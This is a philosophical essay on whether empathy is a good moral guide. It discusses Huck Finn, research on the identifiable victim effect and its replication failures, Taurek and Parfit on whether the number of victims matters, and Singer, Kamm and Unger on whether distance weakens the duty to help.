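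Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that Huck is a poor example to use in defense of sympathy of any kind. When Jim talks of freeing his wife and children, if necessary by having an abolitionist steal them, Huck feels nothing for the family and pities the slave-owner, "a man that hadn't ever done me no harm". In the last part of the novel, Huck and Tom Sawyer could easily release Jim from a locked cabin. Instead, to make the escape more like an adventure story, they fill the cabin with rats and hide a piece of a brass candlestick in his food, which badly damages his teeth. Huck is pleased with how well it worked. Clarke argues that Huck's society shaped his sympathies as well as his principles, so his sympathies cannot reliably correct his principles.

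Huck would fail the surgeon's test from the first section, which was whether she would do the same for a patient she had never met. He shows no sign of wanting to free anyone except Jim, and if he had treated this as a warning of favouritism, he would have reported Jim. The test works for the surgeon because the hospital's rules are reasonable and she only needs to apply them evenly. Neither she nor Huck can use it to judge whether the rules are good. A person who notices that he is making an exception for a friend should therefore consider both whether he is being unfair and whether everyone else deserves the same exception.

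Samuel and Pearl Oliner interviewed several hundred people who had rescued Jews in Nazi-occupied Europe. Over a third had first been moved mainly by feeling for someone in danger. About half had responded to the expectations of a group they respected, such as a church or a resistance network, and roughly a tenth to abstract principle. The rescuers were recalling events from some forty years earlier, and motives are hard to separate even at the time. On this evidence, empathy led many people to rescue those whom official morality condemned, though the norms of decent groups led more people to do so.

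### Acting well against one's own judgment

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck deserves more credit than Bennett gives him. Akrasia is acting against one's own better judgment, as when a smoker lights another cigarette after deciding to stop. Arpaly calls Huck's case inverse akrasia because he acts against his judgment and does the right thing. According to Clarke's account of her argument, Huck keeps noticing signs on the raft that Jim is a person like him. He never thinks this through, but it is why he cannot give Jim up. He therefore acts for the reason that makes the act right, even though he could not state it.

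This condition rules out lucky accidents. In another of Arpaly's examples, an extremist called Ron wants to kill Tamara but spares her because she is Jewish. Ron does the right thing but deserves no praise, because he would have killed her if she hadn't been Jewish. If Arpaly is right about Huck, the feeling that seems to override his judgment is partly a judgment itself, because through it he recognizes something that his official beliefs exclude. Setting his feelings aside to consult his reasons would then mean discarding the best reason he had.

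Clarke accepts that people can deserve praise for acting against their own judgment, but doubts that Huck is one of them. Huck might have come to see only that Jim deserves somewhat better treatment than other slaves. This would explain his lie to the slave hunters equally well, and also why he helps Tom put rats in Jim's hut. Near the end, when Jim gives up his chance of escape to stay with the wounded Tom, Huck concludes that Jim must be "white inside". He makes an exception for Jim without changing his view of other black people. Clarke concludes that people need conscious deliberation to overcome wrongful assumptions. Huck had material for such deliberation, since he knew that abolitionists existed and had heard his father rage about a black man from Ohio who was allowed to vote.

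Clarke probably has the better reading of the novel, but even in that reading Huck understands something about Jim that contradicts his principles. Huck's failure is that he never asks why Jim deserves better treatment. The answer would have applied to Jim's wife and children too.

### Empathy as a kind of knowledge

Arpaly's argument raises the possibility that people can know some things only through their feelings. Martha Nussbaum defended a version of this idea in *Love's Knowledge* (1990). She argues that someone who accepts that a loved one has died but feels no grief has not fully taken in what happened. She says the same of someone who sees that a friend is in need but is not moved.

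Shock is an obvious difficulty for Nussbaum's view. A widow who arranges the funeral calmly and breaks down a month later knew all along that her husband was dead. Nussbaum can say that the widow knew the fact but had not yet recognised what his death meant for her life. That explanation is plausible for one's own losses, but it's less clear what a nurse fails to recognise when she treats a stranger's burns competently and feels little.

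Colin Marshall gives a more exact answer in *Compassionate Moral Realism* (2018). Put briefly, he argues as follows:

1. Perceiving something can put a person in touch with it in a way that true beliefs alone cannot. A sighted person has this kind of contact with the look of a sunset, and a blind person who has read an accurate description of it does not.
2. An experience puts someone in touch with a thing only if it reveals what the thing is like, which requires the experience to resemble it.
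3. Suffering feels bad, and the sufferer wants it to stop.
4. Only an experience that also feels bad, and makes the observer want the suffering to stop, resembles it in these respects.
5. Therefore only an observer who has such an experience is in touch with another person's suffering.

Marshall calls this response compassion, but it also involves emotional empathy, because the observer has to feel something like the sufferer's pain. He concludes that callous people are missing part of reality, even if they make no mistakes in reasoning. If he is right, a clear-headed sadist sees the world less accurately than his victim's friends do.

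Prinz's remark about testimony is a good test of Marshall's argument. If I say something that hurts you and you tell me so, I can regret it without feeling your hurt. People attribute sonar to bats without being able to imagine what it is like, and Prinz sees no reason why they could not recognise distress in the same way. If a patient says that her pain is nine out of ten and has kept her awake for three nights, a doctor who feels nothing can believe her, see that her need is more urgent than that of the man in the next bed, and prescribe the right drug. Marshall can insist that this doctor lacks a valuable kind of contact with her patient's pain. But his conclusion concerns how well she perceives the pain, and his argument does not show that she makes worse judgments or knows too little to act rightly, which is the question Prinz is asking.

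Even so, the doctor understands "nine out of ten" partly because she has been in pain herself. Someone who had never suffered could rank patients by their numbers, but she might have no idea why anyone would give up a year's savings to get from nine to three. The argument from knowledge is persuasive here, but it requires only that the doctor has suffered at some time, and perhaps that she has imagined others' suffering often enough to connect it with her own. She doesn't have to share each patient's pain.

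Testimony also depends on someone who can speak and someone who will believe them. Until the 1980s, many surgeons operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they doubted that babies felt pain as adults do. Parents who learned of this were horrified, and some campaigned against it. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues published a trial in which premature babies who received a strong painkiller during surgery had much smaller hormonal stress responses and fewer complications. The parents' feelings gave doctors a reason to re-examine the practice, but the trial provided much stronger evidence that the parents were right.

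Huck had also learned to distrust what slaves said about their own suffering. White people in his town believed that being separated from family hurt slaves much less than it would hurt them, so they could discount anything a slave said about it. One night on the raft, Huck overhears Jim mourning for his wife and children. He decides that Jim cares for his people as much as white people care for theirs, and adds that it doesn't seem natural. Huck could have drawn this conclusion from what he heard, without sharing Jim's grief. But other white people in Missouri must have heard slaves mourn too, and many of them didn't change their beliefs.

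## Whether concern should grow with the number of people suffering

Huckleberry Finn felt for Jim but gave no thought to the two million or so other people enslaved in the United States at the time. Bloom thinks empathy generally works this way, and has called it "innumerate" because people who feel it respond to one person's suffering and take little account of how many others are suffering. He is making a psychological claim, that people's concern does not grow with the number of victims, and an ethical claim, that it should. Some of the psychological evidence has weakened since he made these claims, and some philosophers reject the ethical one.

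### One named child against statistics

An identified victim is a particular known person in danger. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) reported the best-known experiment on how people respond to one in *Sympathy and callousness*. At a university in Pennsylvania, they paid 121 people five dollars each to fill in an unrelated survey, then handed each person a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced starvation. Others gave figures, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. People who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, and those who read the figures gave $1.17.

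The researchers also taught half the participants about this tendency before they decided. Gifts to Rokia fell to $1.36, while gifts from people shown the figures hardly changed, at $1.26. In another of their studies, people gave $2.38 when they read about Rokia alone but $1.43 when the letter also included the figures. Thinking about the wider problem made people more consistent, but only because they gave less to the child.

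This is awkward for Bloom, who wants people to notice the pull of a single case and correct for it by reasoning. These participants apparently did so and kept the money. Small and colleagues suggest that favouring identified victims may be a "second best" arrangement, since people who stopped might give less overall. They also deny that donors give too much to Rokia or too little to everyone else, because no one knows the correct amount. They fault donors only for being inconsistent.

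Whether sympathy explains the difference is less clear. Participants rated how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt, and their ratings were not significantly higher for Rokia than for the figures. Feelings did predict gifts better among people who read about Rokia without the lesson, so perhaps those people relied more on their feelings.

Later research suggests that the effect is small. In 2016 Lee and Feeley combined 41 results and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and receiving help, which means identification accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in helping. The effect appeared mainly with appeals like Rokia's, which ask for money and show a single poor child who is not to blame for her situation. The three largest studies, one of which had 12,802 participants, found almost no effect.

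Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed these studies and found signs that positive results were more likely to be published. After correcting for this, they estimated the average correlation at 0.002. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that their statistical method pulls estimates towards zero, so a result near zero does not prove that an effect is absent. But Maier and colleagues also ran a new version of the Rokia experiment, which doesn't depend on that method, and found no difference in giving between the child and the figures. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists the attempt as failed and reports that identification explained at most 0.3 percent of the variation in giving.

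The effect has therefore mostly failed to replicate. A photograph of one child may still raise slightly more money than a table of figures, but the original experiment does not prove that people generally care far more about a named child. Strangers did give Baby Jessica a fortune, but television covered her rescue live, and most named children in need receive nothing like that. The failed replication also removes most of the difficulty for Bloom, because if people don't favour Rokia to begin with, there is little reason to think that reasoning made them callous towards her.

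### From one child to two, and from one to eight

Even if knowing victims' names doesn't affect how much people give, they might still give less when there are more victims. In *Compassion Fade* (2014), Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues asked 208 Swedish students how much of 70 kronor they would give to Rokia, to a nine-year-old boy called Moussa, or to both. The students offered an average of 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for two. When another 168 students had real money to give, the averages were closer, at 24.5 and 21.5 kronor. That smaller difference is statistically significant only if the researchers were justified in ruling out in advance that students would give more to two children than to one.

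The students also rated their feelings less positively when there were two children, and differences in feeling accounted statistically for the differences in gifts. However, they were rating how they felt about *donating*. In a further experiment, Västfjäll and colleagues recorded activity in the cheek muscles used in smiling, and found more of it when students looked at one child than at two. A student may be less pleased with a gift that two children have to share and still worry about them just as much. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the pleasure of giving declines than that compassion does.

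Cameron and Payne (2011), in *Escaping Affect*, measured compassion more directly and proposed that people hold it back because they expect it to be costly. In a preliminary study, students thought that helping eight children from Darfur would cost more than helping one. The researchers then showed 120 students either one child or eight, with names and ages, and warned half the students that they would have to say how much they would donate. Students who weren't warned felt more compassion for eight children than for one. Those who were warned felt slightly less for the eight, but the difference could have been due to chance.

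In a second experiment, 60 students moved a slider for a minute to show how upset they were. Only those who were good at controlling their emotions were less upset by larger groups. Their distress never rose as far, rather than rising and then falling, which suggests that they had prevented the feeling in advance. In a third experiment, students told to dampen their emotions felt less for the group than for one child, while students told to let themselves feel did not. If this is right, people who seem unable to feel for a crowd are sometimes regulating their empathy to protect their money or themselves. Cameron's later card-deck studies, in which people avoided empathising because it was hard work, fit this explanation.

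The experiment on donation requests has not held up well. Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues (2022) repeated it with 1,177 Americans in *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*. Participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not they expected a request for money. However, more than half of those who had received no warning expected to be asked anyway, so the instructions may not have created the difference in expectations that the experiment needed. Two members of the team, Slovic and Västfjäll, favour the rival explanation that people have a limited capacity to feel for large numbers. Their own data count against a simple version of this explanation, since concern rose with the number of children. The team did not repeat the other two experiments, so it remains possible that people suppress compassion when it would be a burden.

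The wider literature is also divided. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 95 samples with 13,259 people, concluded that larger groups of victims tend to attract less help. In a classic Israeli study, Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov found that people gave more towards a drug for one sick child than for eight, although the total cost was the same. But 1,835 Americans who later read a similar story offered about the same amount for one child as for eight. They could offer at most five dollars, and many did, which may have hidden a small difference.

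Concern sometimes grows with the number of people suffering, but almost no study has found that it grows in proportion. Hagman and colleagues' participants felt somewhat more for eight children than for one, but far less than eight times as much, and roughly half of them in every condition were willing to donate.

### Which number should matter to a donor

Giving the same amount when more people are in need isn't obviously a mistake. Twenty dollars' worth of rice feeds the same number of people whether ten thousand or ten million are hungry, so a donor who gives twenty dollars in either case may be rational. She should care how many people her money will help, and that number need not rise with the number in need. When Rokia and Moussa had to share a gift, each krona bought about as much food as it would have bought for one of them. Giving less would have been odd, but donors had no clear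 reason to give twice as much.

The Israeli study is a better test because the same sum would save either one life or eight. In another example, which Västfjäll and colleagues take from earlier research, a donation would save one woman's life. People tend to give less when 87 other people are also dying and the donation would still save only her, although it does exactly as much good. Their attention has moved to the people they cannot save. Here, the larger number misleads them, and someone who wanted concern to track only the good a gift does would tell them to ignore it.

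The cases so far assume that saving eight people is better than saving one, other things being equal. Most people find this too obvious to defend, but the American philosopher John Taurek denied it.

### Taurek's argument from sympathy

In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), Taurek imagines that he has some medicine and that six strangers will die without it. One of them needs all of it, while the other five need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin, which gives everyone an equal chance of surviving. His main argument can be put as follows:

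1. Concern for people in danger means caring about what each of them stands to lose, from that person's own point of view.
2. Each of the six stands to lose his life.
3. If the five die, nobody suffers a loss five times as great as one death.
4. So no one on the larger side stands to lose more than the one person on the other side.
5. Therefore the numbers alone give no reason to save the five.

Taurek makes the same point about pain, arguing that minor headaches in many people do not add up to a migraine for any of them. He admits that he would save five valuable objects from a fire rather than one, because he would be thinking of what the world, or their owner, would lose. With people, he cares about what each person would lose rather than what others would lose by that person's death.

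Taurek's argument is an unusual defence of something like empathy. He puts himself in each person's place and finds only single lives, each of which matters enormously to the person living it. Because he does this for all six, he avoids the favouritism that Bloom and Prinz criticise. He would not approve of the donors in Pennsylvania either, because someone who gives more to Rokia after seeing her picture is not giving the others an equal chance.

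Taurek also supposes that the one man, David, owns the medicine. Few people would say that David must give it up and die so that five strangers can live. Taurek infers that it can't be wrong for someone else to give it to David either, particularly a friend. But he thinks friendship would not be enough to cancel a real duty to save the greater number, so he concludes that there is no such duty.

### Parfit's reply

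The British philosopher Derek Parfit answered Taurek a year later in "Innumerate Ethics". Parfit argued that David's permission to save himself doesn't show that numbers are irrelevant, because morality may allow people to give extra weight to their own lives and to those they love. A stranger who has the medicine has no such tie to David. Similarly, a mother may save her own child before two others, but a lifeguard who has never met any of the children doesn't have her reason for doing so.

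Parfit also rejects the idea that one must add the deaths together into a single huge loss that somebody suffers. "Each counts for one," he writes. "That is why more count for more." A rescuer can give the same weight to saving each person and still save the five, because five people each receive that weight.

Parfit seems to me plainly right that a sum of pain need not be felt by anyone. Ten headaches in a year are worse for a person than one, though she never feels all ten at once. Taurek could answer that the ten headaches belong to one life, so she can look back and regret them all, whereas five strangers share no life from which anyone could regret five deaths. Their real disagreement is over whether an outcome can be worse even if no one person loses more in it than someone else would lose in the alternative. Parfit thinks it can, and Taurek asks whom it would be worse for.

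Frances Kamm and Thomas Scanlon tried to justify saving the larger number without assuming that different people's losses add up. If one person is in danger on each side, a rescuer may toss a coin. If a second person then joins one side and the rescuer still tosses a coin, she can complain that her life made no difference to his decision, so her presence should break the tie in favor of saving the two.

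The argument is appealing, but a follower of Taurek can reply that she did make a difference, since she now has the same even chance of survival as everyone else. She breaks the tie only if we add her claim to her neighbour's and weigh the two together against the claim of the person on the right, and Taurek denies that claims combine in this way. His view is hard to accept because it implies that a rescuer who could save either one person or a million would toss a coin, with an even chance of letting the million die. Some philosophers soften this with a weighted lottery, which would give the one person a one-in-six chance against five others and almost no chance against a million.

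Taurek himself allows numbers to matter in some circumstances. He describes a coastguard captain who can evacuate either a large group at one end of a volcanic island or a small group at the other. Suppose the boat belongs to all the islanders, and they could have agreed on a policy before anyone knew where they would be when the volcano erupted. Each would have wanted the captain to go to the larger group, because that policy gives each islander the best chance of being rescued. Taurek thinks the captain should then follow it, though he would not have to if the boat were his own. This concession applies widely, because governments and hospitals mostly spend money that belongs to everybody.

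### Counting only comparable harms

Parfit's reply can also lead to an uncomfortable conclusion, because if more people always count for more, enough headaches must outweigh a death. In Scanlon's example, a technician called Jones is lying under fallen equipment in a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match to millions of viewers for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour left. Most readers think someone should free Jones at once, however many viewers there are.

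A middle view explains both reactions. Numbers count when the harms on each side are comparable, so a rescuer should save five lives rather than one, and perhaps should save a thousand people from losing their legs rather than one person from dying. Harms that are trivial beside the greater one don't count, however many people would suffer them. Alex Voorhoeve has proposed that a smaller harm is comparable to a greater one if a person could decently choose to avoid the smaller harm himself rather than save a stranger from the greater. Someone might decently refuse to give up both legs to save a stranger's life, but nobody could decently let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

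Voorhoeve's test, like Taurek's argument, considers people one at a time, but it then adds up the claims that pass. The test relies on sympathy only to judge how bad something would be for each person, which sympathy is reasonably good for, and uses arithmetic to combine the claims.

A lost leg is comparable to a lost life, a lost foot to a lost leg, a lost toe to a lost foot, and so on down to a headache. If enough of each harm outweighs one instance of the next worse harm, then enough headaches seem to outweigh a death. To avoid this conclusion, defenders of the middle view have to deny that these comparisons can be chained together, though most people assume they can.

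Alastair Norcross, who accepts that enough headaches would outweigh a life, argues that people already behave as if he were right. A much lower speed limit would save lives, but most people support a higher one because it is convenient. A good reply from the middle view is that each driver accepts a tiny risk to herself in exchange for a convenience she enjoys, and nobody is asking a known person to die so that others can get home sooner. But someone will still die because of the higher limit, and whether that matters to the argument depends on whether we should judge such choices by the risk each person runs or by the deaths that result.

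### One trapped miner or a safer mine

A mining company has enough money for one project. It can rescue a trapped miner who will certainly die otherwise, or it can reinforce another mine and cut the risk of death from 3 percent to 1 percent for each of 100 miners. On average, the reinforcement would reduce deaths from three to one, saving two lives.

The people the reinforcement would save are statistical victims, meaning that some of them will come to harm but nobody yet knows which. The hungry children in Malawi were anonymous to the donors, but they were already hungry. Unlike people who may never be born, all hundred miners exist now. If their risks are independent, the reinforcement has about a 13 percent chance of saving nobody and about a 60 percent chance of saving two or more.

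On an aggregating view, the company should reinforce the mine, because saving two lives is better than saving one. Cutting the risk of death by 2 percentage points for each of a hundred people is, on this view, as good as rescuing two people for certain. If the work cut the risk only from 3 percent to 2 percent, the two projects would be equally good, and the company could choose either.

The philosopher Johann Frick asks what complaint each person could make against the company's decision. If the company reinforces the mine, the trapped man can complain that it let him die when it could have saved him. If it rescues him, each of the hundred can complain only that his own risk is 2 percentage points higher than it might have been. None of their individual complaints is nearly as strong as the trapped man's, so on this test the company should rescue him.

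The number of miners makes no difference to the test. If the reinforcement protected 10,000 people, it would save 200 lives on average, and the trapped man's complaint would still be the strongest. Frick avoids this conclusion by treating complaints as only one part of morality. He thinks total welfare also matters and can outweigh them when enough is at stake. This is sensible, but it means complaints alone don't settle the case of the hundred miners. Someone still has to judge whether one extra life is enough to outweigh the trapped man's complaint.

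Other philosophers who reason from complaints would count them differently. Without the reinforcement, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one of the hundred will die. That person will have lost as much as the trapped man, even though his risk beforehand was only 3 percent. If the company considers the complaints people will have after the event, it must weigh probable deaths against a certain one. The middle view would then treat the harms as comparable and favour the reinforcement. If the company instead considers each person's risk beforehand, a change of 2 percentage points may look too small to set against a death, and the middle view would favour the rescue. The middle view therefore does not settle the miners' case until its defenders decide which complaints to count.

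It also matters whether the risks are independent. Suppose the only danger is a collapse that would kill all hundred at once, and the reinforcement cuts its chance from 3 percent to 1 percent. The work still saves two lives on average, but there is a 98 percent chance that it makes no difference. An aggregating view and Frick's test each give the same verdict as before. But the company can no longer say that someone in that mine will almost certainly have a complaint based on their own death.

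Slote defends empathy with the example of trapped miners. People feel more for men who are in danger now than for men who may be in danger later, and on his theory the obligation to rescue them is correspondingly stronger. *The Critical Link Between Tangibility and Generosity* reports a similar pattern among doctors, who are more likely to recommend inexpensive extra tests and in-person visits when deciding about one patient than when making policy for patients in general. But empathy may explain less of this preference than Slote supposes. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, tested four possible causes of the preference for identified victims and found that an important one was the share of the endangered group that help would save. If a rescue would save the only trapped miner, and reinforcing the mine would save two men out of a hundred, the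 percentages make the rescue look better, though they have no bearing on how much each death matters.

Caspar Hare defends the claims of what he calls statistical people. If the company reinforces the mine and everyone survives, it can't identify the two people it saved. There may not even be a fact about who would have died, since a small change in the shifts or the rock could have put different men under a fall. Hare denies that the company therefore had less reason to help. Someone who cares about each of the hundred has a reason to improve each man's chances, and doesn't need to know, even afterwards, who was saved.

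In "Should We Wish Well to All?" (2016), Hare argues more generally that one should do what is expected to be best for everybody. This principle does not decide the original case, because the reinforcement is much worse for the trapped man, but it does decide a variation in which a fall has trapped one of 101 miners and nobody yet knows which. Digging him out raises each miner's chance of survival by about 1 percentage point, since each has a 1 in 101 chance of being the trapped man. Reinforcing the tunnels where the others will work raises it by about 2. Every miner, thinking only of himself, would prefer the reinforcement, and it is now also the better choice by Frick's test.

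Suppose a roll call then reveals who is missing. Under Frick's test, the company should now switch to the rescue, and this would be true whoever was missing. A company that followed the test would therefore know in advance that learning the name would change its decision, even though the name gives no information about how many people will live or how much their lives are worth.

The same influence seems to affect donors. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) asked people to help a charity build a house for a needy family. People gave more when the letter said the charity had already selected the family than when it said the charity would select one, although neither letter revealed who the family was. Given the record of similar findings, this result needs to be replicated. If it holds up, it isolates the least defensible form of the preference, since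 these donors had no face or story to respond to.

Frick's best answer is that the roll call changes what the company can tell the miners. Before it, the company could tell every miner that reinforcing the tunnels gave him the best chance of survival. Afterwards, it has to tell one man, or his family, that he would have accepted a risk he never agreed to take. That is a serious objection when the company imposes the policy on people who had no say. It is much weaker if the miners agreed to the policy when they took the job, as Taurek's islanders might have agreed on where to send their boat. Miners would probably not agree to a policy of never attempting rescues, since each of them works better knowing that somebody would come for him. They might well agree to a limit on what the company spends on any one rescue, so that it can still afford to reinforce the tunnels.

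## Whether distance weakens the duty to help

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer argued that people in rich countries have demanding obligations even to strangers with whom they have no connection, however far away those strangers live. If he is right, empathy misleads people whenever it draws them to the nearest sufferer instead of the one they could help most. If distance does weaken the duty to help, the preference for nearby people that Bloom and Prinz criticize may be partly justified.

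### Singer's drowning child

Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, wrote while poverty, a cyclone and a civil war were driving at least nine million people in East Bengal from their homes. Keeping the refugees alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and all donors together had given about £65 million. Britain had given £14.75 million, a small fraction of what it had already spent on developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner. Singer's argument runs as follows:

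1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. By giving money to relief organisations, we can prevent such suffering and death without a comparable sacrifice.
4. Therefore we ought to give the money, and it is wrong not to.

Singer supports the second premise by imagining that he walks past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. He ought to wade in and pull the child out, because muddy clothes matter very little compared with a child's death.

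Singer also offers a moderate version of the second premise, which requires us to prevent something *very* bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. The strong version would require people to keep giving until another gift caused them or their dependents as much suffering as it relieved, leaving them little better off than the refugees. The moderate version lets them stop earlier, but it still rules out buying new clothes just to look well dressed. Singer believes the strong version and offers the moderate one to show how much would have to change even if he is wrong.

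Someone could reject both versions by holding that our only duty to strangers is not to harm them. *Peter Singer Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, an online study guide to the essay, uses the pond example to counter this view. A man who walks past the drowning child did not push the child in, but nearly everyone thinks he has done something terribly wrong. The philosopher John Arthur raised a stronger objection to the moderate version, which depends on what counts as morally significant. Under that version, a man who sincerely thinks that fashionable clothes matter could keep buying them. Singer conceded in a later postscript that this makes the moderate version too weak, though he expected most people to admit that they spend a good deal on things that don't matter by their own standards.

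### Feeling less, owing less and knowing less

When people say that distant strangers have a weaker claim on us, they may mean that we feel less for them, that we owe them less, or that we know less about how to help them. Any of these could be true without the others.

People almost certainly feel less for those who are far away. Adam Smith imagined a European sleeping soundly after an earthquake in China. In four recent studies of Chinese participants, *People Who Identify with All of Humanity Make Less of a Moral Distinction Between Close and Distant People* found that moral concern was highest for family and close friends, lower for fellow citizens and lower still for foreigners. Singer accepts that we are more likely to help someone we can see, but denies that we can infer from this whom we ought to help. Slote and the care ethicist Nel Noddings, however, tie obligation more closely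 to how people respond to one another.

Singer also accepts that ignorance can be a good reason for helping neighbours first. He thought expert observers and fast transport had mostly removed this reason, because a relief organisation could direct aid to a refugee in Bengal almost as effectively as a donor could help someone on her own street. He was too confident, since a donor can be right about what she owes distant people and still harm them. In his postscript, he saw a serious case for refusing aid to countries that did nothing to slow their population growth, which would have been a disastrous policy if the forecasts behind it were wrong.

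### Kamm's matched cases

The child in the pond and the refugee in Bengal differ in more than distance. The passer-by can see the child and finish the rescue himself, and perhaps nobody else is there. The donor has to trust an organisation, millions of others could also give, and most of the refugees will still be hungry afterwards. The American philosopher Frances Kamm therefore constructed pairs of cases meant to differ only in distance.

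Butterfill, in lecture slides on moral psychology, quotes a pair of cases from Kamm. In both, I am visiting a foreign country where many children are drowning in a pond, and I alone can save one of them, by putting $500 into a machine that sets off rescue equipment. In the first case I am walking past the pond, and in the second it is in a distant part of the country. Kamm thinks I have a stronger duty to pay when I am near. Since the cost and the chance of success are the same, and the children are foreign to me in both cases, she concludes that distance itself matters.

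However, I see the children in the near case and only know about them in the far one. The psychologists Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann ran experiments to separate distance from the factors that usually accompany it. The apparent effect of distance disappeared once they controlled for how directly the helper had learned of the need, whether helper and victim belonged to the same group, and how effective the help would be. In one comparison, people thought a nearby bystander had a stronger duty than a distant one to warn somebody in danger, but only if being nearby made the warning more effective. When both bystanders could send a text message, people judged their duties equal.

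Kamm's case for distance relies heavily on intuitions about examples, and most people in the survey did not share hers once the examples were properly matched, though a survey cannot settle what people owe one another. According to the University of Southampton's summary, she also argues that each of us sees the world from a particular place, where close things seem more important, and that morality permits us to act from that perspective. On this view, someone who does so, for example by putting her own projects first, also takes on strong duties to the people near her.

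It is unclear why the duty to help should depend on physical distance. Suppose a woman is on a video call with a friend in another country. While he is away from his desk, she sees a stranger collapse in the room, and only she can call an ambulance. What she sees on the screen holds her attention more than anything on the street outside, and her duty to call is surely as strong as it would be if the man had collapsed in her own kitchen.

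Kamm (2012), in *The new problem of distance in morality*, argues that comparing near strangers with far ones states the problem too narrowly. Distance might also matter if, for example, I am abroad but my boat is moored beside a drowning man. I may well have a special duty to let someone use it to save him. But the boat's position matters because it makes the boat useful, and Nagel and Waldmann's participants seem to have relied on the same explanation.

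### Unger's sedan and envelope

The American philosopher Peter Unger defended Singer's conclusion in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996) with two cases. In the first, a driver who isn't rich has lovingly restored a vintage car. He meets a man who has cut his leg on barbed wire while trespassing and will lose it unless someone drives him to hospital. The driver leaves him there because the blood would ruin the leather seats, which would cost over $5,000 to repair. In the second, someone receives a letter from UNICEF explaining that a gift of $100 would save more than thirty children, and throws it away.

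Most people condemn the driver and excuse the person with the letter. Yet the driver would have had to pay fifty times as much, and the money would have saved a leg rather than thirty lives. The injured man was also partly to blame for his injury. Distance does not explain the difference either. Unger changes the story so that the driver hears the injured man over the radio from ten miles away, and the driver still seems to behave badly if he ignores him. Unger thinks we judge the driver harshly because the injured man's need is conspicuous. He thinks we excuse the other person because thirty children seem so few compared with all those who will die anyway. The donors who gave less to save one woman when 87 others were also dying apparently made this mistake too.

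UNICEF's figure came to about three dollars per child, which was much too low. Charity evaluators such as GiveWell now estimate that even very effective charities need several thousand dollars to save a life, so someone who threw away Unger's envelope probably did not let thirty children die. But the driver would have paid roughly that much for new seats, and people still expect him to pay it to save a leg.

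### Special ties and the limits of sacrifice

Many of Singer's critics care less about distance than about relationships. Like Parfit, they think a parent may save his own child first. Singer replies that special responsibilities are a useful arrangement, because societies usually run better when people look after their own lives first. But he thinks the extreme evil of starvation overrides them. This is a strange explanation of why a father should feed his daughter, and most parents would reject it.

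Even if the critics are right that a father may put his daughter first, that does not justify the way most people spend their money. His tie to her justifies buying her dinner before feeding a stranger, but not buying himself a second car. The child in the pond is a stranger too, so family ties cannot explain why he would have to save that child but not one in Bengal.

The strong version's demands are a more serious problem. Suppose a different child falls into the pond every hour. A man who gave up his job, his sleep and his marriage to keep pulling them out would be a hero, and it seems harsh to call him a wrongdoer if he eventually went home. Arthur thought people may give their own interests extra weight just because those interests are theirs. Singer answers that this conflicts with the impartiality that any moral judgment involves, but Arthur could reply that everyone has the same permission,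 which is a form of impartiality.

Liam Murphy, a legal philosopher, proposed a different limit, that each person must do only what would be her fair share if everyone did theirs. Singer had considered a similar argument, that he need give only £5 because the refugees would have enough if everyone in his position gave that much. He replied that the others would not give, so people would die if he stopped at £5. Singer's pond example supports this reply. If two children are drowning and the only other bystander refuses to help, a man who pulled out one child and left the other as somebody else's share would disgust us.

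Some limit on how much a person must help is still plausible, but it does not depend on distance. The man at the pond is exhausted from rescuing child after child, even though they are all drowning within a few yards of him. Similarly, if a person may stop giving at ten percent of her income, that limit by itself gives her no reason to spend the ten percent on her own town.

### The order of love

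In a January 2025 television interview, US Vice President JD Vance defended a ranking of obligations. America's *U.S. bishops thank Pope Francis amid migration issue struggle* (2025) reports that he said Christians love their family first, then their neighbour, their community and their fellow citizens, and "after that, you can focus and prioritize the rest of the world." He added that the far left had inverted this order. When critics objected, he told them to look up *ordo amoris*, Latin for "the order of love", and asked whether anyone really thinks they owe a stranger thousands of miles away what they owe their own children.

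Pope Francis replied on 10 February, without naming him, in a letter to the American bishops about mass deportations, *Letter of the Holy Father Francis to the Bishops* (Francis, 2025). He wrote that "Christian love is not a concentric expansion of interests" that gradually reaches other people and groups. He thought Christians should learn the true order of love from the parable of the Good Samaritan, who stops for a wounded man from a hostile people. He also accepted that a country may regulate migration and protect itself from violent criminals.

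A parent clearly owes a child more than he owes a stranger, which answers Vance's question about his children, and Francis did not deny it. But the parent may still owe the stranger something before his family, town and country have all they want. Vance's phrase "after that" suggests he does not.

Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian whom both sides of the dispute invoked, supports Vance's ranking of obligations by closeness, but not the idea that we must help people in that order. In the *Summa Theologica* he says that, other things being equal, we should help those most closely connected to us. But he adds that we should sometimes help a stranger in extreme need before our own father, if our father's need is less urgent. He gives no general rule for choosing between a closer person and a needier one, and leaves the choice to the judgment of a prudent person. Aquinas also says in the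 same work that whatever a man has in superabundance belongs by natural right to the poor, a passage Singer quotes in response to the charge that his own view is extreme.

JD Vance has invoked "ordo amoris", the order of love, to argue that we should put family and fellow citizens before people elsewhere. The phrase goes back to Augustine, who thought that we should love everyone equally. Since we can't help everyone, he recommended helping those whom time and place happen to bring close to us, much as we might draw lots. On this view, closeness is a way of choosing between people with equal claims, but Vance's argument requires those close to us to have stronger claims.

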